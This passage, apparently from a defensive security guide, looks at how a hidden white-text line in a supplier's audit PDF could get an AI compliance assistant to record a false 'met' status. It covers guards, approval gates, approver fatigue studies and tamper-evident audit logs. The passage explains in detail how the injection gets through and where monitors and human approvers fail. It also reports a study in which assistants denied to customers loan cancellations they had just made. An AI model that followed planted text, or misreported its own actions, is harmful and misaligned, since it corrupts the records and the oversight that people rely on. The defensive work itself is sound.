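*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model instead of labels. That model receives the user's request, a short history and the proposed call, but not the document. It checks whether the assistant may use the tool, whether the call serves the request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. Only 0.65% of attacks succeeded, but all the attacks tested were handwritten and none were adapted to the defence.

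Such a guard would probably catch an email to a stranger. But it would have no basis for blocking the false "met" status, because the analyst asked for a status update and the call makes one.

### When the document itself is false

SUP-0217 may not need a hidden line to get a false result recorded. If its report stated the false retest claim openly, the reading model would correctly extract "passed", and a fixed plan would record "met" as designed. Jacob and colleagues exclude such deception from their definition of prompt injection and acknowledge that their method does not prevent it.

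Labels can help here if they record who could have written a document, which FIDES allows. Either the auditor or SUP-0217 could have written a report that SUP-0217 emailed, but only the auditor could have written one that the company downloaded from the auditor's own website. The company can therefore let the assistant record "met" without review only when the supplier could not have written the report, and send every other "met" to a person.

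The rule does not need to cover "not_met", since a supplier has little reason to invent a failure. If the auditor signs the file digitally and the company's software verifies the signature, SUP-0217 is no longer a possible writer, because adding a line of white text would invalidate the signature.

The main drawback is that suppliers send most reports themselves, so at first a person would have to check almost every "met". The company could reduce these checks by asking audit firms to deliver reports directly. An auditor can also be wrong or dishonest, but to get a false report through, the supplier would have to deceive or corrupt an outside firm instead of editing a PDF.

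### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. It limits the damage from any attack that gets past the other controls.

The server already checks that the analyst may change the finding. The assistant should also have only the analyst's rights when it reads and exports data. If it instead uses one account with every analyst's rights, which developers often find easier, a hidden instruction in a document could make it open a file that the analyst has no right to see.

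Each session should also cover only one supplier. The company's tools already refuse findings and documents from other suppliers, but text from an earlier review could remain in the context. If an analyst finished SUP-0217's review and began a competitor's in the same conversation, the hidden line could influence the competitor's result. The server should start each review with an empty context.

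Sessions should be read-only by default. An analyst who wants to know what a report found needs only search_documents and read_document. When the analyst clicks a button to update a control, the server can add set_control_status before the assistant reads anything.

Costa and colleagues tested a similar measure, in which a model removed unnecessary tools at the start of each task. Successful attacks fell from 152 to 20 without the use of labels. Using a button is safer than letting a model choose, but neither protects the tools that a task needs, such as set_control_status for a status update.

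### A comparison of guards with two real models

In November 2026, Aljumaily and colleagues compared prompts, detectors and guards on the same 13 tasks, which they wrote for an agent with 12 tools. Five tools were for reading and seven were for actions such as sending email, writing files and changing industrial settings. A separate program checked whether the agent had done anything the user's request did not authorise.

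The four guards were progressively stricter. The weakest checked only whether the task permitted the tool. The next two also checked the arguments, the second more thoroughly than the first. The strictest, the task-bound guard, allowed only the specific actions the request authorised and stopped confidential data from leaving.

The researchers first tested the guards without a model, using 33 variations of harmful calls. They then ran two small open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attack episodes and 78 ordinary ones for each defence. Two of them checked samples of the automatic scoring by hand and agreed with it in at least 96% of cases.

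| Defence | Harmful variants admitted, of 33 | 1.5B: attacker's call proposed / goal achieved | 7B: attacker's call proposed / goal achieved | Ordinary tasks completed, 1.5B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% / 66% | 86% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | – | 65% / 65% | 55% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Warning and marked text | – | 47% / 42% | 42% / 40% | 54% / 100% |
| Marked text and detector | – | 12% / 10% | 0% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
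| Tool check | 27 | 63% / 42% | 88% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 | 67% / 10% | 81% / 21% | 73% / 100% |
| Thorough argument checks | 6 | 67% / 9% | 81% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Task-bound guard | 1 | 64% / 1.3% | 84% / 7.7% | 71% / 99% |
| Task-bound guard, marked text and detector | – | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 44% / 100% |

With the task-bound guard, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, but the guard allowed only 1.3% and 7.7%. The guard also helped the smaller model complete more ordinary tasks, because without a guard that model took unauthorised actions in 40% of ordinary episodes.

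The simple and thorough argument checks look equally good when tested with real models, but they differ greatly on the 33 variants. The models proposed harmful calls in their plainest form, which both sets of checks could recognise. An attacker who studied the checks would try other forms, and 18 of the 33 would get past the simple checks. A team that tests its checks only by running a model could easily miss this weakness.

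The attacks that passed the task-bound guard matter most for compliance. All of them occurred in one task, where the agent was allowed to write a status report and the planted text made the report false. Each task had 12 attack episodes, so the 7B model's 7.7% attack success rate (12 of 156) means that the attack succeeded every time on that task. The guard was very effective at blocking unauthorised actions, but it did not protect against false statements in authorised ones.

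The detector's perfect result with the 7B model is encouraging, but the attacks were fixed and nobody tried to get past it. Both models are far weaker than those a company would probably buy in late 2026, so how often they followed injected instructions is a poor guide to current products. The task-bound guard's rates were low partly because its permissions matched the list that the scoring program used. A company has to write its own permissions and will make mistakes.

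### What the study simulated

The study's results on human approval, tracking untrusted text and attackers who adapt all come from a simulation. It used the same tasks and guards but replaced the model and the reviewer with formulas. Aljumaily and colleagues assumed that a fresh reviewer catches 90% of harmful calls and misses more as requests accumulate. They also assumed that 40% of ordinary sessions read untrusted text, and that the software keeps track of this in 95% of attack episodes.

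They rated each harmful action from 0 to 10 by the tool it used. Writing a file scored 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, changing an industrial setting 9, and sending out confidential data 10. The table gives their simulated results for the worst case, in which the model always obeys the attacker and tries every known variation.

| Simulated defence | Episodes with an unauthorised action | Episodes with an action rated 8 or more | Average harm, 0–10 | Approvals per ordinary task |
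|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0 |
| Task-bound guard | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Guard, with approval for ratings of 8 or more | 23% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| The same, with approval from 3 upwards after reading untrusted text | 9% | 0% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Approval without a guard | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 0.60 |

Requiring approval for the highest-rated actions added nothing, because the guard had already blocked every harmful one, but requiring it for permitted actions that followed untrusted text helped. If the software completely lost track of untrusted text, average harm returned to 0.69, the same as with the guard alone.

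Approval without a guard failed because the attacker could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake. Even with a reviewer who never tired, severe actions occurred in 92.6% of episodes. Refusing every request after the first in an episode cut the rate to 17.3% under the standard assumptions. Real reviewers may do better or worse than the formula predicts, but the argument against unlimited requests does not depend on the exact numbers.

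### How a compliance team should rate a false status

The study gives a false report 3 out of 10 because it bases the rating on the tool and ignores the content. That is reasonable for a file that somebody will check before use. Falsely marking a requirement as "met" deserves a much higher rating, because compliance records exist to prevent this error and other people may rely on the record for years. The supplier also has an incentive not to report the mistake.

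The rating changes the study's conclusions. In the simulated worst case, the task-bound guard let through harmful actions in 23.1% of episodes, all rated 3, which gives the average harm of 0.69. If a false record scored 9 instead, the average would be:

0.231 × 9 ≈ 2.1

The share of episodes with a severe action would rise from zero to 23%. Nothing about the guard or the attack would have changed.

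The thresholds need to change too. In the study, a call needs a person's approval if it scores 8 or more, or if it scores 3 or more after the session has read untrusted text. Almost every session at the payments company reads untrusted text, so if every change to a record scored 3, a person would have to approve all 300 or so changes a month. If the company raised the lower threshold to 5 to save work, none of them would need approval, and the false "met" would go through.

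The company should therefore score each change rather than the tool. A change in the supplier's favour, such as recording "met" or closing a finding, could score 9, and other status changes could score 3. With the second threshold at 5, only the favourable changes would need a person's approval. They would need it even if the software had failed to track which text was untrusted, because the threshold of 8 applies to every session.

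The company could later waive approval for a "met" that came directly from an auditor, but this would depend on the provenance label being correct. The server should treat a value with no label as if it came from the supplier.

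## Deciding which calls need human approval, and what the approver must see

An approval gate holds a tool call until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. The payments company needs one for calls like the false "met", which fits the analyst's request and which software cannot recognise as false. But people miss many of the bad requests they review, and more when requests are frequent. So the company should rarely ask for approval, and should show the approver evidence not written by the assistant.

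### A rule for choosing the gated calls

The company can ask three questions about each call:

1. Can the company undo the call, including anything other people have learned from it?
2. Does the call have legal effect? It does if it changes someone's rights or duties, or alters a record that people use as proof of compliance.
3. Could untrusted text have influenced the call in favour of whoever wrote the text? The provenance labels answer this.

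A person must approve any call that is irreversible and has legal effect. A call with only one of those properties needs approval if untrusted text could have influenced it in favour of whoever wrote that text. Every other call that passes the guard can run immediately.

In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also cared whether they could undo an agent's action and work out afterwards what had happened.

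| Call | Can the company undo it? | Legal effect? | Could untrusted text favour its writer? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| search_documents, read_document | Nothing to undo | No | No | Nobody |
| set_control_status, to a better status | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the auditor delivered the report directly | A second analyst |
| set_control_status, to a worse status | Yes | Yes | No | Nobody |
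| close_finding | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the same exception | A second analyst |
| request_evidence, ordinary supplier | Not after sending | No | No | Nobody |
| request_evidence, supplier under investigation | Not after sending | Yes | Yes | The officer in charge of the investigation |
| export_file | Yes, the file stays inside the company | No | No | Nobody |

Changing a control from "not_met" to "not_determined" also counts as a change to a "better" status and needs approval, because it removes a recorded failure. The server can compare the old and new statuses without calling a model. A wrong "not_met" could hurt the supplier, but the supplier will probably object and an analyst can correct it.

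Evidence requests need more care, because requiring approval could itself reveal an investigation. If only the emails to suppliers under investigation waited for an officer's approval, an analyst who noticed the delay could guess the reason. The company can avoid this by holding all evidence requests until the end of the day. The delay also lets an analyst cancel an email requested by mistake.

Some calls should never reach an approver. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that blocks calls on a forbidden list, runs calls on a permitted list and sends only the rest to the user. The user can adjust the rules for a task but cannot override the organisation's prohibitions. The payments company's server already refuses calls that name another supplier's finding, and approvers should not be able to override that refusal, because doing so would only give an attacker another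 chance to get the call through.

### How existing products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveys 21 agent products as of April 2026, using public documentation. Fifteen pause for human approval. Most of those ask about one command or tool call at a time and show the raw text of the command or less.

Many also offer an "always allow" button, which stops further requests of the same kind. Each click lets the agent do more without asking, and only two of the products let users narrow those permissions again. An analyst who clicked the button for a true "met" would also have approved the false "met", so the payments company should leave the button out.

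Other products ask for approval only when an action would leave a sandbox, an isolated workspace that limits the harm the agent can do. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that this cut approval requests in its coding assistant, Claude Code, by 84%. A sandbox works well against leaks and damage to other systems, but it would not stop the assistant from recording a false "met", because the assistant has to write to the compliance records to do its job.

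A research system called RTBAS estimates the risk of each action and asks for human approval only for the risky ones. In its published tests, it stopped every targeted attack and lost only 2% of useful work, but none of the 21 products had adopted it. None of the products showed users labels marking data as trusted or untrusted either, so a company that wants these labels on its approval screen will probably have to build them.

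Wang and colleagues argue that the vendors' shared reliance on people shows that human judgement is more dependable than a model's. That reliance is weak evidence, since an approval button is easy to build and moves responsibility to the user. In August 2026, after the survey, Anthropic also began making an automatic check the default in Claude Code, one of the best-known products, in place of most approval requests (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

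In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) criticise commercial agents for tending to offer only constant requests for approval or an AI check that users cannot always control. A compliance tool can avoid both by using fixed rules, like the one above, to choose the few calls that a person must approve.

### What the approver should see

The server should build the approval screen from its own records. For the false "met", the screen might look like this:

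```text
CHANGE        Record backup encryption at SUP-0217 as met
              (finding FND-0412)
STATUS NOW    Not met, since last year's audit
STATUS AFTER  Met
EVIDENCE      Audit report, page 14, emailed by SUP-0217
              UNTRUSTED: the supplier could have edited this file
              "Backups at the main site were stored unencrypted."
WHY YOU       The change helps the supplier, and the supplier
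              sent the evidence
OPTIONS       Approve | Reject | Hold and ask the auditor
```

A fixed template turns the call into plain words, so nothing in the PDF can change the description. The old status comes from the database. The reason for escalation includes the part of the gating rule that applied, so the approver knows what to check.

The source passage is the most useful part of what the approver sees, and the hardest to get right. Here it contradicts the proposed status, so an attentive approver would reject the change. But the reading model supplied the page number, and a hidden line could make the model cite a harmless page instead. The server should therefore also search the report for the control's name and show every passage it finds.

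The approver should be able to see an image of the page beside the text that the software extracted from it. Breitinger and colleagues' perception gap then helps expose hidden text, because the supplier's white-on-white line appears in the extracted text but not in the image. The server can highlight such differences. It should show the extracted text without links or formatting, inside a marked box, so that a document cannot imitate the screen's own labels.

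An approver can't tell from a passage alone whether a plausible claim is true. If the report contained a false claim of a retest, the passage would still match the new status. For such cases, the approver can choose "hold", which sends a question to the audit firm using contact details from the company's records, not from the report.

#### Why the assistant's summary is not enough

The document that produced the false "met" may also have shaped the assistant's explanation of it. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when an attacker has compromised their assistant. The 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with help from an assistant that a hidden note in a CV could influence. Only 8.6% noticed an attack. Technical experts often did worse than others, because they trusted the assistant's process and paid less attention to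 the content.

An analyst who has just read in the assistant's summary that the auditor found the backups encrypted may skim page 14 and see what they expect. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight mention it by name. The screen should therefore show the assistant's summary after the evidence, with a label, or leave it out.

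A general warning that the assistant can make mistakes probably won't help much. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the assistant. The effective warnings interrupted the work and made it easy to check the assistant's claim. The relevant passage is easier to check when it appears beside the approve button than when the approver has to follow a link to a 90-page report.

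#### A test of four approval screens

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters what the approver sees. In one example, a user tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected instruction makes the assistant copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so an approver who sees only the request has no reason to reject it.

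Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The exact call, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
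| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts around the consequence may have helped further, but the difference between the last two screens after statistical adjustment was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 requests with either screen.

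The payments company has removed the free-text fields that would allow the invoice attack, but approvers can still be misled in a similar way. If one approver wrongly accepts a status of "met", the assistant can then propose closing the finding, and the screen will correctly show the control's status as "met". A second approver might take that status as independent support, although it came from the same PDF. The close_finding screen should therefore show when the status last changed and which document the change relied on.

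In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate recorder supplies the facts and never uses the assistant's account of its actions. The screen also shows when evidence is missing. The payments company should do the same when, for example, its software cannot extract the text of a scanned page. Otherwise, the approver could take an empty evidence box as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Making sure the approved call is the one that runs

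Approval binding guarantees that the software runs exactly the call the person approved. Without it, the software could run a different call, however carefully the person reviewed the original.

The European Union's rules for online payments are a good model for human approval. Under Delegated Regulation 2018/389, a bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code must be specific to both, so changing either one invalidates the code. A criminal who obtained the code for a €50 payment to a shop could not use it to send €5,000 elsewhere.

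For a status change, the finding and the new status correspond to the payee and the amount. The payments company can bind an approval to them in five steps:

1. When the assistant proposes a call, the server stores the complete parsed call. With it, the server stores the finding's current status and a hash of the source document, a short code that changes if the file does.
2. The server builds the approval screen from this stored copy, which the assistant cannot edit.
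3. The approver's decision applies only to that copy, and the server records the approver's name and the time.
4. Just before the call runs, the executor compares it with the stored copy. It also checks that the status and the document are unchanged, and that nobody has used the approval already.
5. If anything differs, or the approval has expired, the executor refuses the call and the assistant must request a new approval.

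The comparison should include the current status because the approver accepted a change from a specific value. If a colleague has since recorded a new audit result, the approver decided on outdated information.

Kumar (2026), in *Loopjacking*, found released agent products that let a person's approval of one action authorise a different one. An approval button alone is therefore not proof of binding, and a buyer should ask the vendor to show in a test system that each approval is bound to the action the person reviewed. Kumar requires the action that runs to be "materially equivalent" to the one reviewed, which allows for harmless differences in formatting. The payments company's calls have only two fields, so it can require an exact match.

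#### Queues and expiry

A call that needs approval may wait for hours. In ClawGuard, it joins a queue and the assistant pauses. If the user rejects the call or does not answer within a set time, the software blocks it and logs the event. Unanswered calls have to be blocked, because otherwise an attacker's call would go through whenever the approvers were too busy to respond.

Zhao and colleagues report strong results against several kinds of injection, but their software automatically denied every approval request during those tests. The results therefore do not measure how well people review these requests.

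The payments company's assistant does not need to wait for approval. The server has stored the call, so it can end the session, discard the context with the planted text and run the call later if someone approves it. One working day is a reasonable time limit for approval if the team handles a few requests a day. After that, an analyst can start again with the current documents.

### Who may approve what

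Separation of duties is a long-standing control in accounting and banking. One person proposes a transaction and another approves it, so neither can complete it alone. When an assistant proposes a change, the analyst who asked for the update counts as the proposer. The server should refuse that analyst's approval, even if the analyst has permission to change the record.

The analyst who requested the update has probably read the assistant's answer and wants to finish the review, so a colleague who starts from the approval screen is more likely to notice that page 14 conflicts with the new status. Requiring a colleague's approval also protects the company if an analyst is secretly helping the supplier. A second AI model cannot replace the colleague, since the same document could mislead both models.

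If an analyst and an approver each missed 10% of bad calls independently, only 1% would get past both. They provide less protection than this because they read the same page and may make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has checked. The company should make the approver solely responsible for comparing the evidence with the proposed status, so that the approver does not rely on the analyst to do it.

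Approvers also need authority over the particular change. A second analyst could approve routine status changes, while a manager approves closing a serious finding. Only the officer in charge of an investigation should approve messages to the supplier involved. An employee who manages a commercial relationship with a supplier should not approve anything in that supplier's favour.

Two gaps could make these rules ineffective. An analyst who can type "met" directly into the database can bypass the gate, perhaps just to save time, so the same approval rule should cover manual changes. Someone who can edit the gating rule can also remove the gate, so changes to the rule and to the list of approvers should need two people from outside the team that reviews suppliers.

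### How many requests people can review well

The assistant makes about 300 changes to records a month. If an approver needs two minutes for each one, reviewing them all takes:

300 × 2 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours a month

Suppose 150 of those changes favour the supplier. The gating rule requires approval only for these, which takes 5 hours. If auditors deliver enough reports directly that only 60 of these changes rely on documents the supplier could have edited, approval takes 2 hours.

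Preserving approvers' attention matters more than saving time. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who approve many actions stop looking closely at them. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but that figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue because most of the requests are probably harmless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on a coding task. In each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session, but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests.

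Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result because it supported the company's decision to replace most approval requests with an automatic check. The testers also had no project of their own to protect. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, but it screens for destructive actions and for data leaving the user's environment, so it might not block a false "met". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

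People did better in smaller studies where bad requests were more frequent. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass.

| Reviewers | Bad requests shown to each reviewer | Share approved |
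|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | 1 per session | 86.4% |
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 7 of 18 | 40.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with a short description | 6 of 12 | 55.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, with the consequence and evidence | 6 of 12 | 24.2% |

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but people who expect bad requests are probably more alert to them. Injected documents are probably rare at the payments company, as the dangerous command was in Anthropic's experiment, but the company's approvers are professionals whose job is to compare claims with evidence. So none of these rates is a safe estimate for a compliance team.

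#### Limiting repeated attempts

Even a good reviewer becomes a weak control if an attacker can keep asking. Suppose an approver misses 10% of bad calls, which is better than any group in the table. If a planted instruction makes the assistant propose ten bad calls, the chance that the approver accepts at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%

If the server allows only two requests, the chance falls to:

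1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%

Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation also favoured a strict limit, but a limit helps much less when reviewers miss more bad calls. At the 24.2% miss rate of the best screen in the table, an attacker who gets two requests has a 43% chance of success. At the miss rate of Anthropic's testers, the chance is 98%. These calculations assume independent decisions, but a real approver who has caught one bad call may examine the next more carefully.

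A limit of two would also obstruct an honest report that resolved all five of SUP-0217's open findings. The server could instead stop the task after two rejections and send the document to an analyst to investigate. The chance that at least one bad call gets through is still 19%, because the approver has to catch the first two bad calls. But an approver who misses one may miss others before the second rejection.

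#### Fewer requests, and harder ones to wave through

Sending people fewer approval requests does not necessarily improve their decisions. In one version of Yan's test, a model approved eight harmless actions itself and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, no better than the 40.3% among participants who reviewed all 18 actions.

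The simulated day was probably too short for the extra requests to tire anyone. Some participants may also have liked what the assistant proposed, since 88% of those asked about every action approved an unrequested call to the airport. The study is therefore weak evidence against reducing monthly requests from 300 to 60, but it suggests that each approval screen needs to show better evidence if the queue is shortened.

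In another version, participants wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The payments company should set its gating rule centrally and use fixed refusals where it can. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, software that blocked detected violations cut one agent's harmful actions from 52 in 120 runs to 6, without any human decision. Approvers are more useful for cases that software cannot settle.

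People also seem to engage more with larger decisions. Users of Claude Code reject only 3% of its requests to take a single action but 39% of its plans. They may reject many plans over taste rather than safety. Still, the company could show all the changes proposed from one report on a single screen, with the evidence and a separate decision for each.

The company can measure how often its approvers miss errors by adding test requests to the queue. Each would propose a status that its source passage contradicts, and the server would never run it. Three tests among 60 monthly requests would give 36 tests a year. If the approvers caught all 36, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate for such cases would be about 8%. If they missed several, the company should stop relying on human approval alone and confirm every favourable result with the auditor.

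## Keeping an audit log that shows what was done and why

Even a careful approver will sometimes accept a false "met", and the payments company may not find out until the next year's audit. It will then need to know which document led to the change, who approved it and which other records to recheck. The database's own history is not enough because it shows only that the executor's account changed the field, as it would for a correct change.

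An audit log is a protected record of what the assistant read and proposed, which calls the guard allowed, and what the executor did.

### One call, field by field

For the false "met", the company would record the following:

| Field | Value in the example | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| User and session | Analyst A-17, session S-881, review of SUP-0217 | Identifies who asked, and groups everything that shared one context |
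| Request | "Update backup encryption from the latest audit report" | Shows whether the call matched the task |
| Versions | Both models, the system prompt, tool schemas, guard rules and server software | Identifies the set-up that produced the call |
| Documents read | D-5120, hash 9f3a, emailed by SUP-0217 | Identifies the exact file and who could have written it |
| Reading model's answer | "passed", page 14 | Shows where the false value entered |
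| Proposed call | C-3307: set_control_status, FND-0412, met | Preserves what the acting model produced |
| Schema result | Valid | Separates malformed calls from harmful ones |
| Guard decision | Hold: the change helps the supplier, who sent the evidence | Shows which rule applied |
| Approver and view | Analyst A-09, approved at 14:20, with a copy of the screen | Shows what the approver could have noticed |
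| Call as executed | set_control_status, FND-0412, met | Confirms what ran |
| Record before and after | not_met, then met | Lets an analyst reverse the change |

The server receives these facts at different times, since an approval may come hours after the proposal. Nobody should be able to fill in an old entry, so the company writes a separate entry for each event and puts the call's number, C-3307, on all of them. It also logs refused calls.

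To identify the system that made a decision, the log needs the version of the software around the model as well as the model's name. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, ran four open-weight models on 156 cases in a simulated bank, changing only that software. One model handled 93.6% of the cases correctly when a second copy of it reviewed its actions, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in the prompt. Another model's results hardly changed. This difference between models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Still, version numbers are easy to log, and without them the company could not tell which decisions a faulty release had affected.

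The log should also record each search and the passages it returned, because a list of the documents an assistant opened would not show that it had missed the right one. In Huyut's search-only set-up, the models broke a rule in 17.1% of episodes where the search found no relevant policy, compared with 10.3% where it found some.

The copy of the approver's screen helps the company decide what to fix. If the auditor's sentence about unencrypted backups was on the screen, A-09 overlooked it, and the company may need to send approvers fewer requests or train them better. If the sentence was missing, the fault is in the software that builds the screen.

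Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, propose similar records for an assistant that sorts money-laundering alerts. Each piece of evidence has a permanent identifier, a timestamp, a source type and a label showing who may see it. They add that regulators increasingly expect banks to be able to trace closed alerts as well as escalated ones.

### Why the executor writes its own entry

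The guard can log only the call it approved, which in the simulated airline attack was not the call that ran. The executor should write its own log entry from the call it runs, and separate software should compare the two entries. That software should alert someone immediately if the entries differ or if a call ran without an approval the rules require.

For a database change, the executor can save the new status and the log entry in a single transaction, so the database keeps both or neither. Because a sent email cannot be undone, the executor should log that it is about to send the message, send it, and then log the result. If it cannot write the first entry, it should not send the email.

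Reads should be logged with the same care. In 2025, a security researcher reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the access appearing in the customer's audit log, which Microsoft later fixed. At the payments company, the server that supplies a document's text should log the read before it sends the text to a model.

A saved conversation is a poor substitute for these entries. Huyut's models broke a rule in 287 of 3,120 episodes, and in 26.1% of those the assistant denied to the customer that it had taken the action it had just taken. Typically, it cancelled a loan after the 14-day withdrawal deadline, then replied that the deadline had passed and it could not cancel. A manager who checked only the conversation would have counted this as a correct refusal.

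The exact percentage is uncertain. Two models labelled the messages, and Huyut checked 100 episodes by hand. The simulated customer also followed a script that assumed a refusal, which may have prompted some of the denials. But anyone who reviews an assistant's work can avoid the problem by sampling the executor's entries instead of the chats.

### Why the model's explanation does not prove the cause

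If an analyst investigating the false "met" asked the assistant why it proposed the change, the assistant would generate new text rather than read back the computation that produced the call. In the company's divided design, the acting model never received the PDF, so it could report only that the reading model had returned "passed". The reading model received the PDF, but the hidden line could influence its explanation as well as its answer.

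One of Huyut's set-ups shows that a model's explanation can contradict its action. The model wrote a list of actions and then a message to the customer, all in a single response. In several episodes it corrected its date calculation partway through the message, but the cancellation was already in the list and the software carried it out. The corrected reasoning could not have caused the action, because it came afterwards and led to the opposite conclusion.

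An explanation can also cite real evidence that did not determine the decision. Torres and colleagues tested this by changing a fact in an alert and checking whether the recommendation and the explanation changed accordingly. Their system scored 0.98 out of 1 for valid citations but 0.76 on this test. The alerts were synthetic, so the scores may not carry over to a real bank.

The company can also test what caused the false "met" by removing the hidden line from a copy of the PDF and running both files ten times each in a test system, with the logged versions of the models and prompts. If the original produces "passed" nine times and the clean copy never does, the hidden line almost certainly caused the error. If both files produce "passed" equally often, the model probably misread the page, and the company should check its accuracy on other reports.

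The test works only while the company has the original file and access to the same models. A vendor may withdraw a model within a year or two, so the company should run the test as soon as it suspects an injection. The company should also keep the assistant's explanation, labelled as a record of what the assistant told the analyst.

### Append-only storage and hash chains

An employee who helped the supplier might want to edit the log afterwards. Append-only storage makes this harder because the accounts that write to the log can add entries but cannot change or delete them. Some storage services can also lock entries until a set date, so that even administrators cannot alter them.

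A hash chain makes tampering visible if someone gets around those restrictions. For each entry, the software computes a hash from the previous entry's hash and the new record:

*hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ₋₁* || *recordᵢ*)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, *h₀*.

Suppose someone changes the approver's name in entry 1057. If that entry's hash is recomputed, it won't match the stored one. If they replace the stored hash too, entry 1058 no longer matches, because its hash depends on entry 1057's original hash. Deleting, inserting or reordering entries in the middle of the log breaks the chain in the same way.

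But the hash function is public, so an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can change entry 1057 and recompute every later hash to produce a valid chain. This takes an ordinary computer seconds for a log of 100,000 entries. Removing the newest entries is even easier, because the remaining hashes still match and don't need to be recomputed.

The company can detect both changes if it keeps a copy of the latest hash outside the log. Every hour, the server could send the newest hash and entry number to an account that the external auditor controls. If the auditor holds the hash of entry 1100, the company's log must produce the same hash at that entry. To hide a change to an earlier entry, the intruder would need different text that gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find such text for SHA-256. Changes to entries written since the last copy, up to an hour's worth, could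 still go undetected.

| Problem | Chain alone | Chain with an outside copy of the latest hash |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits one entry and leaves the later hashes | Detected | Detected |
| Someone edits an entry and recomputes all later hashes | Missed | Detected if the copy is newer than the entry |
| Someone deletes the newest entries | Missed | Detected if the copy covers them |
| The executor writes a false entry | Missed | Missed |
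| The software never logs an event | Missed | Missed |

For the last two problems, the company needs a second source. It can compare each day's changes in the compliance database with the executor's entries, and the mail server's list of sent messages with the logged evidence requests. If the database shows 15 status changes and the log contains 14, someone should trace the unlogged change while people still remember the day's work.

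### Tracing the false "met" through six entries

Eleven months after the false "met", SUP-0217's auditor tells the company directly that the supplier never encrypted its backups. An analyst corrects the status and searches the log. The relevant entries, in shortened form, are:

| Entry | Date | Session | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | 3 March | S-881 | Read D-5120 (hash 9f3a) from SUP-0217; answer for FND-0412: passed |
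| 1057 | 3 March | S-881 | Ran set_control_status for FND-0412: not_met to met |
| 1203 | 19 March | S-896 | Read D-5163 (hash 9f3a) from SUP-0217; answer for FND-0415: passed |
| 1211 | 19 March | S-896 | Ran set_control_status for FND-0415: partly_met to met |
| 1388 | 2 April | S-914 | Looked up the control status for FND-0412: met, last changed by entry 1057 |
| 1390 | 2 April | S-914 | Ran close_finding for FND-0412: open to closed |

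The analyst works backwards to the document, then forwards to everything it may have affected:

1. Entry 1057 made the false change, in session S-881.
2. That session had read one document, D-5120. The analyst compares its page images with the extracted text and finds the hidden line.
3. A search for the hash 9f3a finds a second session, S-896. The supplier had sent the same file again and the document store had given it a new number, so a search for D-5120 would have missed it.
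4. The two sessions changed two control statuses, one linked to FND-0412 and one to FND-0415.
5. A search for later uses of those statuses finds S-914. It never opened the PDF, but it closed FND-0412 because the control's status was already "met".

The company therefore needs to recheck two control statuses and a closed finding. The status linked to FND-0415 may be correct, since the hidden line mentioned only backup encryption, but the company should confirm it with the auditor. It should also check any session that read the file without changing a record, because an analyst may have entered the result by hand.

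A search by hash finds only identical files. If the supplier had opened the PDF and saved it again, the hash would probably have changed. The company should therefore also search for the hidden line in the extracted text of all its stored documents, including those from other suppliers, who may have copied the trick.

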